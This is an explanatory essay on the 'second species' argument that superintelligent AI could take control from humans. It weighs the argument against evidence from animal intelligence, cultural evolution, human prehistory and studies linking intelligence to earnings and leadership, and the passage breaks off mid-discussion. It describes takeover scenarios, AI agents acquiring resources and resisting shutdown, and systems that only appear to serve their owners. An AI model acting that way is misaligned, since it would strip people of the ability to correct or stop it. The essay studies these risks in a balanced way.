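# Can humans stay in control of a superintelligent AI?

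## The argument that a more intelligent species takes control

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It would outperform any human at scientific research, planning, persuasion and business strategy, as well as at chess and arithmetic, where machines overtook people long ago. Nobody has built such a system, but some leading AI companies openly aim to build general-purpose AI of human ability. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) expect developers to have strategic and economic reasons to go further.

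The worry that people might lose control of intelligent machines is about as old as computer science. In a 1951 lecture in Manchester, Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that people should at some stage expect them "to take control". In *If We Succeed*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) traces the prediction to a simple argument. Intelligence gives humans power over other species, and people will build machines of superhuman intelligence, so people will face the problem of keeping power over things more powerful than themselves. This inference from human dominance over animals to AI dominance over humans is the dominance argument, also called the "second species argument" or the "gorilla problem".

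### The vocabulary

Russell defines an agent broadly, as anything that perceives and acts, including thermostats, corporations and nations. Writers on AI risk usually mean something narrower: a system that pursues a goal by planning and acting over many steps without a person choosing each step. For example, a program is an agent in this sense if a shopkeeper tells it to raise profits and it then changes prices, rewrites the advertisements and orders new stock on its own. A tool, or non-agentic AI, answers, predicts or computes on request and leaves the goals and actions to people, as a route planner does when it displays three ways to the airport and the driver picks one. Either kind of system can be good or bad at its task.

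Power is the means to bring about outcomes against resistance, such as money, allies, legal rights, information, weapons and access to machines. A landlord who can lawfully evict a tenant has power over the tenant, however clever the tenant is. Control is the collective ability of humans to decide what happens and to correct or stop an AI system whose behaviour they reject. An electricity company keeps control of its grid software if its engineers can shut the software down and run the grid by hand. The engineers have little control if a shutdown would black out the country for a month, even though they can still carry it out. People can have control without directly holding the most power. For example, a minister may be able to dismiss a general who commands far more force.

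Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. Bales and colleagues recount a small failure of alignment in a boat-racing video game. Developers rewarded an AI system for scoring points, which seemed a reasonable stand-in for racing well. The system steered the boat in circles, collecting points, and did not win the race.

### From gorillas to machines

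In the short essay *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) argued that humans owe their position on Earth to their brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth. In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom (2015) observed that the fate of chimpanzees depends more on humans than on chimpanzees, even though a chimpanzee is about twice as strong as a fit man, pound for pound. Only some 250,000 generations have passed since the two species' last common ancestor, which he thinks is too few for complicated new mechanisms to evolve. He concludes that fairly minor changes in the brain must account for the difference between using broken-off branches as tools and building ballistic missiles, and that a further change in what does the thinking could matter as much.

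The gorilla comparison comes from Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted in a Cato Institute review, he writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line around ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have essentially no future except the one humans "deign to allow". The gorilla problem is whether humans can keep "their supremacy and autonomy" in a world with much more intelligent machines.

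The research group AI Impacts has written the reasoning out in steps. In AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024), an existential risk being one that threatens human extinction or a comparably lasting loss, the steps are roughly these:

1. Humans dominate other animal species mainly because humans have superior abilities to think and to coordinate.
2. If another "species" appears with abilities superior to those of humans, it will dominate humans in the same way.
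3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

A longer version, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, mentions only cognitive abilities in the first step, not coordination. The difference matters because coordination requires a group, while a single mind can have cognitive abilities. The longer version also adds that the future would lose most of its value once humans lost control of it. This claim needs a separate argument, because being dominant does not determine how a party will act. AI Impacts points out that powerful countries do not generally wipe out weaker ones, and that most colonised countries eventually became independent.

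Bostrom gives two reasons why people might be unable to switch off a superintelligent AI. First, they may come to depend on it so heavily that no practical off switch exists, as with the internet. Second, chimpanzees had every reason to stop humans but never did, because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and a superintelligent agent would do this better than humans do. The second reason applies only to agents, because a system such as a route planner, however good, makes no plans about its own survival.

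### A sudden seizure or a slow gain

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) distinguishes two scenarios that supporters of the argument have in mind. In one, superhuman AI rapidly overpowers humanity. It might design a technology nobody can resist, outwit its opponents, or first go through an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI repeatedly improves its own design, faster each time. In a 2009 essay, Bostrom allows that such a cycle could finish in weeks or even hours. In the other scenario, AI systems gradually gain the larger share of money, influence and decisions over years or decades, because they earn more, win more contests and hold more useful positions than humans do.

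A rapid seizure of control requires an AI to gain a very large lead in ability before people can react. A gradual gain requires only a modest advantage, provided the advantage lasts and AI systems can keep or direct what they earn, but it also gives people time to notice and change the rules. An objection to one route may not apply to the other. For example, showing that no AI could invent a decisive weapon in an afternoon does not show that an AI couldn't gain control by managing investment funds for thirty years.

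Bales and colleagues add that a lead in individual ability is only one way for AI to become powerful. Software is easy to copy, so many merely capable systems could together hold great power if the copies cooperated. Humans might also hand over power voluntarily, for instance if a military puts AI in command of its drones.

### What the bare inference leaves out

The dominance argument is not valid as it stands, because the premises about humans and animals could be true and the conclusion about AI false. AI Impacts reached this verdict in *Scenario* (2024), a page on malign AI agents taking control of the future, but it calls the argument "somewhat suggestive" and allows that someone may yet construct a valid version. The argument fails at its second step, which turns one case into a general rule. Elephants, for example, are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in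 any recognisable sense. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who likes the argument as a short way to explain the risk, concedes in a passage AI Impacts quotes that it is "very far from airtight logic".

Humans would also start with more resources than an AI system. They already control the land, the laws, the weapons and the power stations, while the AI would begin with whatever people gave it or failed to guard. Similarly, a company that won its market with a clever invention may keep that market even when a rival has a cleverer one, because the company now has factories, customers and money.

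Three more premises would supply most of what the argument is missing. One is that humans became dominant because of their intelligence, and that an AI could have the same kind of intelligence. This premise must concern particular abilities, since a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but has no power over anyone. A rival explanation attributes much of human dominance to cumulative culture, the knowledge and tools that people pass on and improve over generations.

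The argument also assumes that AI can rise far enough above humans for the comparison with gorillas to fit. An AI only slightly better than the best human scientist would not have the advantage over humanity that humanity has over gorillas, and at some tasks the best human performance may already be close to the best possible. Russell takes the danger very seriously, but he rejects the picture of a single scale on which machines climb past people. He writes that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. He therefore expects no single moment at which AI exceeds human intelligence. The argument can still hold, because superiority at the tasks that bring power would be enough, but "more intelligent" has to be defined task by task.

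The last premise is that the AI acts on goals that conflict with human ones. Supporters defend it with two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so high intelligence does not guarantee decent goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain subgoals, such as getting money and computing power and staying in operation, help with a wide variety of final goals, from proving theorems to selling shoes. If both are true, a capable agent with a harmless-looking goal could still come into conflict with people over resources or over attempts to switch it off.

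Critics have challenged both points. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a system with truly general intelligence would reflect on its goals and revise the absurd ones. Bales and colleagues discuss this objection in their review and reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without such reflection. The review also covers a criticism from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, which I find harder to answer.

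He notes that the goals that matter are the ones future systems will actually have, which will depend on what developers intend and how they train the systems. A thesis about most possible goals may be true but have little bearing on the few that people choose.

The gorilla comparison has the same weakness. Gorillas had no say in what humans were like, whereas people design AI systems, test them and can refuse to deploy them. Bales and colleagues accept this in principle but caution that, in practice, well-meaning developers and regulators may be unable to prevent bad behaviour if it is hard to foresee before release.

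Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, builds most of this into the argument from the start (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with broad abilities at or above the human level). He defends the claim that, without a concerted effort at prevention, there is a significant chance of all four of the following:

1. People will build AIs much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
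3. Those goals will be misaligned with human ones.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

Ngo is most confident of the first claim, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident of the second, judging each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. He also remarks that humans needed a relentless drive to survive and thrive, as well as intelligence, to succeed. Since the argument needs all four claims, moderate doubts about each add up. A reader who gave each claim a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the ones before it, would give the whole argument about 41 per cent, which is still far too high to ignore.

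Many of the most important objections from here on come from Grace's 2022 essay. She grants for the sake of argument that people build "superhuman" AI, meaning systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and then looks for gaps in the rest of the argument. Human success may come more from shared knowledge than from individual intellect. People with AI tools may nearly keep up with AI agents. Employers may avoid systems they cannot trust, some tasks may leave little room for improvement, and money or social standing may matter more than intelligence. Her last objection is that the same reasoning would make corporations a threat to human existence, since they also pursue goals and exceed any individual's abilities, yet people do not generally see them as one. She thinks enough of these uncertainties might resolve badly for existential risk from AI to be a reasonable concern,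 but she sees no basis for calling it overwhelmingly likely.

### Handing decisions over

People could also lose control without anyone taking it from them. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out the argument from inferiority, in which AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, so people give them most of the decisions where competence matters. Humans then make too few decisions to control the future. The conclusion is that the future will be bad by human standards, because it is outside human control. Driving may be an early case, if having a human drive becomes a disadvantage and then becomes rare. AI Impacts also includes a step in which AI systems manipulate their way into decisions nobody gave them, but that would be taking control, so it belongs with the dominance argument.

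The argument from inferiority assumes less than the dominance argument. It may be enough for the AI to be cheaper or faster than people. The AI does not have to be a superintelligence, think better than people, or seek power. In a 2014 remark quoted by AI Impacts, the AI researcher Paul Christiano observed that direct human control becomes harder when machines do nearly all productive work, including management and investment.

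One objection is that people do not usually lose power by owning superior software. A firm that lets a program schedule its deliveries makes fewer decisions than before but is, if anything, better able to get what it wants. For this reason, AI Impacts judges the argument suggestive but invalid as stated. The objection is strong for the software people have used so far, because the owner sets the goal and can tell a good result from a bad one, but it is weaker when the owner cannot tell. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk, compares humans to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child could not tell from interviews, work trials and references which candidates cared about his interests and which were only good at appearing to.

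AI Impacts suggests treating AI systems as people treat companies, as a partial remedy. Few passengers could run an airline, but they can follow its record and fly with a competitor. How well this works for AI depends on whether people would notice bad service in time.

### What AI researchers believe

The difference between a tool and an agent also divides people who work on AI. Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 per cent responded, and 87 reached the final third of the questionnaire. About 66 per cent of respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent worked in AI safety.

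Before reading any material on risk, they rated a series of statements:

| Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
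| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |

Respondents who expected AIs to remain tools also tended to think that people could turn them off and that others exaggerate the risks, an outlook Field calls "AI as controllable tool". Those who believed that AIs develop drives for self-preservation tended to worry about catastrophe, an outlook he calls "AI as uncontrollable agent". These are correlations, and many individuals may hold a mixture of the two outlooks. The sample is also small and self-selected. It included around ten safety researchers at most, and most of them came through a single fellowship programme, so their near-unanimous rejection of the claim about turning AIs off is weak evidence.

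Field suspects that much scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Only 21 per cent of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 29 per cent of that group expected AIs to be mere tools, compared with 41 per cent of the others. But worrying about AI could also be what leads people to read about it. Field also gave each respondent a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and opinions hardly changed. This counts somewhat against his explanation, but less than five minutes of reading is a weak test of how knowing the arguments well would affect opinions.

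## How humans came to dominate other species

The dominance argument starts from the claim that humans dominate other animals and that they do so because they think better. Whether humans dominate depends on what the word means, because they rank first by some measures and far from first by others.

### What counts as dominance

The simplest measure of dominance is the quantity of living matter. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) combined hundreds of studies to estimate the mass of carbon in each major group of living things.

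| Group | Billion tonnes of carbon |
|---|---|
| Plants | 450 |
| Bacteria | 70 |
| All animals | 2 |
| Fish | 0.7 |
| Livestock | 0.1 |
| Humans | 0.06 |
| Antarctic krill (a single species) | 0.05 |
| Termites | 0.05 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 |

Humans make up about 3 per cent of animal biomass and weigh roughly as much as the world's termites, though these figures are rough and the total for animals could be wrong by a factor of five. Among mammals, humans and their livestock outweigh all wild species more than twenty times over. A later census by Milo's team, announced by the Weizmann Institute of Science, put livestock at about 630 million tonnes and wild land mammals at about 20 million. But weight is a poor measure of power, since livestock outweigh the people who control them.

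Geographical range is also a poor measure of dominance. Humans live on every continent except Antarctica, where they keep research stations, which is an unusually wide range for a large mammal. But brown rats and house mice have spread almost as far, mostly by travelling with people, and bacteria live even in rock beneath the sea floor.

Humans stand out much more in their power to destroy. Between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago, around half of all land mammal species heavier than 40 kilograms died out, and Bar-On and colleagues count human activity among the causes. They estimate that the total weight of wild land mammals has since fallen about sevenfold, and that whaling and other hunting cut the weight of marine mammals about fivefold. But this kind of power doesn't require a brain, since cyanobacteria changed the whole atmosphere more than two billion years ago by adding oxygen to it.

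AI Impacts uses a measure closer to control. It says that when humans and other animals want the same land for different purposes, humans tend to get their way. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts farmland and pasture at about 4.8 billion hectares, more than a third of the Earth's land, and most of that was once forest, grassland or marsh where other animals lived. Humans win much more reliably against wolves and gorillas than against insects and microbes. Tsetse flies, for example, carry a disease that kills cattle, and for centuries they kept herders out of large parts of tropical Africa.

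Humans nearly always prevail over other large animals when their interests conflict. The question is whether intelligence explains this.

### Whether cleverer animals do better

If intelligence generally brings dominance, cleverer species should tend to prevail. A defender of this idea could answer the example of elephants and moths, or Grace's version with gnats, by pointing out that such animals barely compete, so neither has much to gain from the other. A fairer test would give many species the same problem and see which cope. Biologists have done roughly this, using brain size relative to body size as a crude measure of intelligence.

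People have been releasing mammals in new places for centuries, on purpose and by accident. *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments* (Sol, Bacher and colleagues, 2008) examined 446 of these releases, of which 343 succeeded, meaning that the animals founded a lasting population. Brain size relative to body size predicted success, even after the researchers allowed for other influences, such as how many animals people had released. Neither brain weight nor body weight alone did. The coefficient for relative brain size was 1.45 on a logarithmic scale of odds, with a standard error of 0.64, so species with larger brains for their body size probably have an advantage, but it could be anything from slight to very large.

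Evidence from other animals is mixed. *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011) found a similar advantage for larger-brained amphibians and reptiles in six of seven world regions, all except Australasia. According to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*, John Drake studied 39 species of introduced fish and found that fecundity and parental investment mattered but brain size did not. Colonizing a new place can also lead to larger brains. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* reports that larger-brained bird families were no more likely to have island species, and that island birds' brains seem to have grown mainly after their ancestors arrived.

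In a world full of humans, large brains seem to be a handicap for mammals. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) compared the brain sizes of 474 species with their status on the Red List, the international register of threatened species. It used path analysis, which separates a trait's direct effect from its effects through other traits. Brain size had no detectable direct effect on extinction risk, but it raised the risk indirectly. Larger-brained mammals have longer pregnancies and wean their young later, so their numbers recover slowly after losses.

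In a second analysis that considered all the traits together, longer pregnancies and later weaning were associated with greater risk, with coefficients of 0.49 (95 per cent interval 0.08 to 1.05) and 0.51 (0.16 to 0.81) respectively. The interval for brain size itself, −1.07 to 2.11, was too wide to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. Among the 94 primates in the sample, larger brains were also directly associated with greater risk.

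Eric Abelson studied carnivores that lived over the past 40 million years and found that, for most of them, doubling brain size went with considerably lower odds of extinction, although it made little difference for the largest tenth of species. UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores* contrasts this with his earlier finding that, among living mammals, larger-brained species were more often endangered. Abelson's explanation for the difference is that humans have changed the conditions under which animals go extinct.

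These results damage the dominance argument less than they might seem to. A slightly better brain may help an animal survive a drought or find unfamiliar food, but it does not help an orangutan keep its forest when a company wants the land for palm oil. When one species is very far ahead, differences among the others may stop mattering. Relative brain size is also a poor measure of intelligence, and founding a population or avoiding extinction is far from dominating other species. Still, the results do not support the idea that each increase in intelligence brings an increase in power.

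### How knowledge accumulates

Grace's own explanation of human success begins by comparing Alice, an imaginary genius in the stone age, with Bob, an imaginary average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can have drinks brought to him from across the ocean. Intelligence produced most of what Bob has, but almost all of that intelligence belonged to Alice and the people who lived between them. Bob can also deal with millions of strangers through banks and instant messages, whereas Alice might attend an occasional gathering of several tribes.

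In cumulative culture, people copy a skill, improve it, and pass on the improved version. For example, a girl watches her aunt make a fish hook and copies her closely enough to make one that works. Two people now have the skill, so it can survive the aunt's death. The hook itself also stores some of the knowledge outside anyone's head, and writing, which came much later, stores more. Then somebody changes the hook's shape, perhaps by accident, and catches more fish, so the next learners copy the new shape. After enough rounds of this, the hook is better than anything one person could have designed in a lifetime.

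The number of learners matters too. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich assumed that N learners all try to copy the most skilled person in their group. They typically fall short by an amount α, but their results vary, with a spread β, so a few lucky or gifted learners surpass the teacher. The group's average skill then changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

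If α is seven times β, the skill improves only in groups of more than about 600 people. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, the group must have more than about 4,500. So a large population can improve its tools while a smaller, equally clever one forgets how to make them.

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Henrich describe a real loss of this kind in *The Cultural Niche* (2011). In the 1820s an epidemic struck the Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland and killed many of the older people, who knew how to make kayaks, bows and fish spears. The survivors badly needed these tools but went without them until the 1860s, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills. In *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues dispute the more general claim that population size drives technology, arguing that the evidence linking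 the two is inconsistent. The Greenland case shows that a small group can lose a skill, but it can't establish how strongly population size drives invention.

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich conclude that no individual is clever enough to work out alone how to live in a place like the Arctic. Some of the best evidence comes from stranded explorers. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the local Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers ate nardoo, a fern the Yandruwandha also ate, but probably did not know how to prepare it to destroy an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. Both men died, but their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. All three had grown up in an industrial society, but little of what they had learned there helped them at Cooper Creek.

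Tools can improve without anyone understanding them. Maxime Derex and colleagues tested this in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology* (2019). They asked students to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its spokes. Each student received the last settings the previous student had tried. Over chains of five students, the wheels got faster, but the students' understanding of why did not improve.

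The psychologist Steven Pinker gives reasoning a larger role. In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), he argues that humans succeeded by working out causes and effects, for instance to track and trap animals and remove poisons from plants, and that language and cooperation evolved along with this ability. If he is right, an AI that reasons much better than people might gain a great deal of power through its own reasoning. On Boyd, Richerson and Henrich's account, its power would depend heavily on its access to human knowledge and on the time it takes to try things out.

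### The abilities that culture needs

Chimpanzees learn from one another, and some groups crack nuts with stones while others do not. But no group has developed its stone tools into anything close to human technology. Something in the human mind must let people build on what earlier generations learned, so the cultural explanation still depends on intelligence.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks included following a hidden reward as the experimenter moved it, comparing quantities and choosing a tool. The social tasks included copying a demonstrated solution and understanding where a person was pointing. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both averaged about 68 per cent, and the orangutans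 59 per cent. On the social tasks, the children averaged about 74 per cent and the two ape species about a third.

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that young children have a particular talent for learning from other people, which later lets them acquire the rest of their society's knowledge, rather than being more intelligent than apes in every way. The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the comparison was unfair, because only the children dealt with an experimenter of their own species. This could have widened the gap on the social tasks, but it is less clear why the two groups would then have scored similarly on the physical ones.

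Humans came to dominate other species partly because of their minds, but the decisive abilities may have been copying, teaching and talking. An AI could be far better than people at proving theorems and still lack the social abilities that may have made humans powerful. It could also have those abilities, since present AI systems learn largely from human writing.

### The Neanderthals

Most comparisons in the dominance argument are between humans and far less capable animals, but Neanderthals were much closer to us. They made complex stone tools, used fire and had brains at least as large as those of people today. AI Impacts quotes a passage in which Bostrom asks why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never switched humanity off.

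Neanderthals disappeared from Europe about 40,000 years ago. Tom Higham and colleagues estimated in *The timing and spatiotemporal patterning of Neanderthal disappearance* (2014) that they had overlapped there with modern humans for 2,600 to 5,400 years, so they did not die out as soon as modern humans arrived. But Neanderthals had survived earlier ice ages, which makes it hard to believe that their disappearance after modern humans arrived was a coincidence.

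One explanation is that modern humans had better tools, wider exchange networks or more flexible ways of getting food. *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans* (William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki, 2016) showed that a small group of newcomers could displace a larger resident population if the newcomers' culture was advanced enough. In the model, a growing group invents more, and its inventions help it grow.

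Some researchers think Neanderthals might have died out even without competition from modern humans. In *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity might be sufficient to account for Neanderthal extinction* (2019), Vaesen and colleagues simulated populations of between 50 and 5,000. They found that inbreeding, trouble finding mates and bad luck could together wipe out populations of this size within 10,000 years. Harsh swings in climate may have made matters worse. Some Neanderthals also had children with modern humans, and most people outside Africa still carry roughly 2 per cent Neanderthal DNA, so Neanderthals disappeared partly by being absorbed into the modern human population.

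The lesson for AI depends on how the two kinds of human compared in intelligence, which the archaeological record does not yet settle. If they were about equal, modern humans prevailed through numbers and connections, without needing superior individual minds. If modern humans were somewhat cleverer, a modest lead may have been enough to replace another intelligent species over a few thousand years. Conquests between human societies are better evidence of how much technology and organisation can do.

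### The disappearance of the large mammals

The evidence that humans were responsible is stronger for the mammoths, giant ground sloths and other large animals that died out during and after the last ice age. Extinctions were heaviest in the Americas and Oceania, where people were new arrivals and the animals had not learned to fear them. Large mammals also breed slowly, so even light hunting could kill them faster than they reproduced.

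Climate is the main rival explanation for the extinctions. Ice sheets reached their full extent about 26,000 years ago and melted rapidly between 16,000 and 12,000 years ago, destroying or moving the habitats of many species. But many of the same lineages had survived earlier thaws. Islands provide stronger evidence against climate as the main cause. Mammoths lived on Wrangel Island in the Arctic until about 4,000 years ago, and ground sloths survived in the Caribbean for thousands of years after their mainland relatives died out. A worldwide climate change should not have spared the islands that people reached last. People were probably a major cause nearly everywhere, with climate weakening some populations before or while people hunted them.

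A large brain may have helped some species avoid extinction. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* (Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues, 2022) compared the brain sizes of 50 extinct mammals and 291 living ones by measuring the space inside their skulls. Survivors' brains were 83 per cent larger than those of extinct animals of similar size in the simplest analysis, 53 per cent larger after allowing for differences between major groups of mammals, and 14 per cent larger after accounting for the full family tree. The last figure is the most trustworthy because related species resemble one another anyway. Body size was still by far the best predictor of extinction.

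This finding seems to conflict with the finding that larger brains gave living mammals no direct protection. Perhaps smarter animals could learn to avoid people with spears but cannot avoid people with rifles and bulldozers. The two samples also differ, because today's mammals are the species that survived the first wave of extinctions.

People could wipe out other species without superior weapons, large numbers or any wish to exterminate them. The moa of New Zealand, flightless birds of which the largest weighed over 200 kilograms, died out within about two centuries of the first Polynesian settlement. Richard Holdaway and colleagues estimate in *An extremely low-density human population exterminated New Zealand moa* (2014) that there were fewer than about 2,500 settlers for most of that time. The settlers wanted food, and extinction was a by-product. This supports a central worry about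 AI, that a powerful party can do enormous harm to others without ill will, but it is not evidence about whether an AI would become that powerful.

### Whether humans crossed a threshold

A supporter of the dominance argument can accept nearly all of the cultural account. Perhaps our ancestors' ability to copy and communicate improved little by little until they gained knowledge faster than they lost it. After that, each discovery made others easier. Dominance would then come from crossing a threshold, and we shouldn't expect it to rise steadily with intelligence among weasels, elephants and gnats, because all of them are below that threshold. Henrich's formula has such a threshold, with skill decaying on one side of a critical value and growing on the other.

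The threshold reply explains the animal evidence well, but it rests on a single case. Only the human lineage is known to have crossed the threshold, and we can't infer from one example whether there is another one higher up. The gorilla comparison depends on there being something like a second threshold. If the important step was from no cumulative culture to cumulative culture, humans have already taken it, and a cleverer AI would differ from us only in degree. The difference might still be very large, but we would need evidence about AI to show that, not the history of apes.

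Bostrom, among others, infers from the small differences between ape and human brains that further improvement could produce another enormous leap. In a related objection, Grace argues that some of those differences may have served communication, in which case they are weak evidence about the effects of further improvement. Grace also sees no reason to assume that AI developers would find an equally powerful change just as their systems reached the human level.

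The pace of human history also suggests that crossing the cognitive threshold was not enough. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for most of that time people lived as scattered foragers. The population has grown from a few million before farming to more than eight billion today, with no increase in brain size. Minds like ours were necessary for this growth, but most of it also depended on crops, tools and institutions that people accumulated slowly.

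The best reply to the story of Alice is that AI systems would not have to wait so long, because they inherit much of human knowledge by reading it. Grace thinks they will probably be better than people at learning from it, and a system that shares its discoveries among copies of itself could add to it quickly. She is less sure that everything important has been written down. People learn habits by living among others, and factories depend on know-how that even their owners could not write down. Bob's power also depends on being able to hold a job, own property and have other people listen to him. An AI system could know a great deal and still lack legal rights, such as the right to sign a lease.

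People could also read and use much of what AI systems discover, whereas gorillas never had access to human knowledge. Grace expects moderately superhuman systems to add to a stock of knowledge they share with humans, much as a household today sells its labour rather than trying to found a separate civilisation. This is less likely if the systems keep their discoveries to themselves or if people can no longer understand those discoveries. Ngo's version of the argument, which AI Impacts also quotes, avoids some of the dispute about culture by focusing on the tasks humans use to maintain control. An AI that surpassed people at those tasks would be a threat however humans first became good at them.

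### Living alongside a stronger species

A species with overwhelming power does not always destroy the others. In northern Mozambique, people and wild birds called honeyguides have a mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. The birds lead people to bees' nests, the people break the nests open for honey, and the birds eat the wax. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg, 2016) found that when honey-hunters used their traditional call, their chance of finding a nest with a bird's help rose from about one in six to just over one in two. The bird is far less intelligent than the person but benefits from the partnership because it knows where the nests are, which the person would take much longer to find out.

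Other species, such as rats and pigeons, live off humans without giving much back, and termites mostly live as they would without us. Mountain gorilla numbers rose above 1,000 in 2018, thanks to patrols and veterinary care. But the gorillas' survival still depends on human decisions, and Russell fears that humanity could end up in the same position.

Being useful to the stronger party offers only limited safety. Chickens are among the most numerous birds on Earth because people eat them. Horses fared better for thousands of years, getting food and shelter in return for work. Then engines did the work more cheaply, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960. People bred far fewer horses because they no longer needed them, not out of hostility.

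## How far intelligence brings power among people and societies

Humans and apes differ in language, tools and accumulated knowledge as well as in intelligence. Two people in the same country share most of these things, so comparing them is a better test of how much power extra intelligence brings. The dominance argument depends on this effect being large, because an AI's intelligence would have to outweigh the resources that people already have.

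Grace doubts that the more intelligent party would eventually gain more power. She accepts that intelligence helps people gain power, but so do money, social standing, allies, a reputation for honesty and freedom from discrimination. If Charlotte is cleverer than David but he has more of everything else, Grace knows of no reason to expect that Charlotte will end up with more power. Charlotte might make better use of what she has, so that her resources grow faster than David's, but catching up could still take a long time. If he starts with a thousand times as much and her resources grow 2 per cent a year faster, she will need about 350 years, or about 38 years if they grow 20 per cent faster. In the meantime, David can hire clever advisers or use his resources to stop her.

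### Earnings and wealth

Grace cites an estimate that people with an IQ of 130, roughly the top 2 per cent, earn between $6,000 and $18,500 a year more than people with the average IQ of 100. The same figures appear in Ohio State University's *You don't have to be smart to be rich, study finds* (2007), which announced Jay Zagorsky's finding that each extra IQ point was associated with $202 to $616 more income a year.

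*Do you have to be smart to be rich?* (Zagorsky, 2007) used a survey that follows a large group of American baby boomers and found no statistically distinguishable relationship between IQ and wealth. Zagorsky suspected that people with high IQs save less of their income, although his data could not show why. His income estimates hold other factors constant, which can hide part of the effect of intelligence. For example, if intelligence helps some people get more education, comparing only people with the same education leaves out that benefit.

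Differences in intelligence do not seem to explain the very highest pay. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken an ability test for military service. Ability and pay rose together strongly overall, but above about €60,000 a year average ability levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, or an IQ of about 115. The top 1 per cent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. Fortune (2023) quotes the researchers as finding no evidence that people with extraordinary wages are "more deserving" than those who earn half as much.

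A reply, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, reports the opposite pattern, with the relationship between ability and earnings getting steeper near the top. It finds this both for the average earnings of people with a given ability and for the average ability of people with given earnings. So it's unclear whether intelligence matters less or more at the top of the pay scale.

### Who becomes a leader

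Pay is only one kind of power, and many clever people care more about other things. Leaders of companies and governments have another kind, because their decisions bind others. Sweden has unusually good data on such leaders because nearly all Swedish men once took the military's tests at about 18, before a successful career could have affected their scores.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the records of 1.3 million men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median chief executive of a company with assets above about $1.3 billion had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on a cognitive test. He had scored higher than 92 per cent in an interview in which psychologists assessed qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. He was also taller than 74 per cent of men. Fewer than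 a fifth of these executives were in the top 5 per cent for cognitive ability.

Adams and colleagues combined the three traits, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. On this combined measure, the median large-company chief executive ranked in the top 5 per cent. But more than 100 times as many men had a better combination and worked in management, yet never ran a large company during those years. The executives' pay is even harder to explain by ability. They earned about 12 times as much as the general population, and still 9.7 times as much after the researchers allowed for all three traits.

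Politicians show a similar pattern. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 200,000 people who stood for local or national office in Sweden between 1982 and 2010, about 50,000 of whom won. It includes test scores for the men born from 1951 to 1980. Mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man and members of parliament 0.84, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Elected politicians also scored well above their own brothers, so family background explains only a small part of the difference.

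The researchers compared politicians with people in other prestigious jobs in 2011. Both tests are scored from 1 to 9, and the average man scores about 5 on each.

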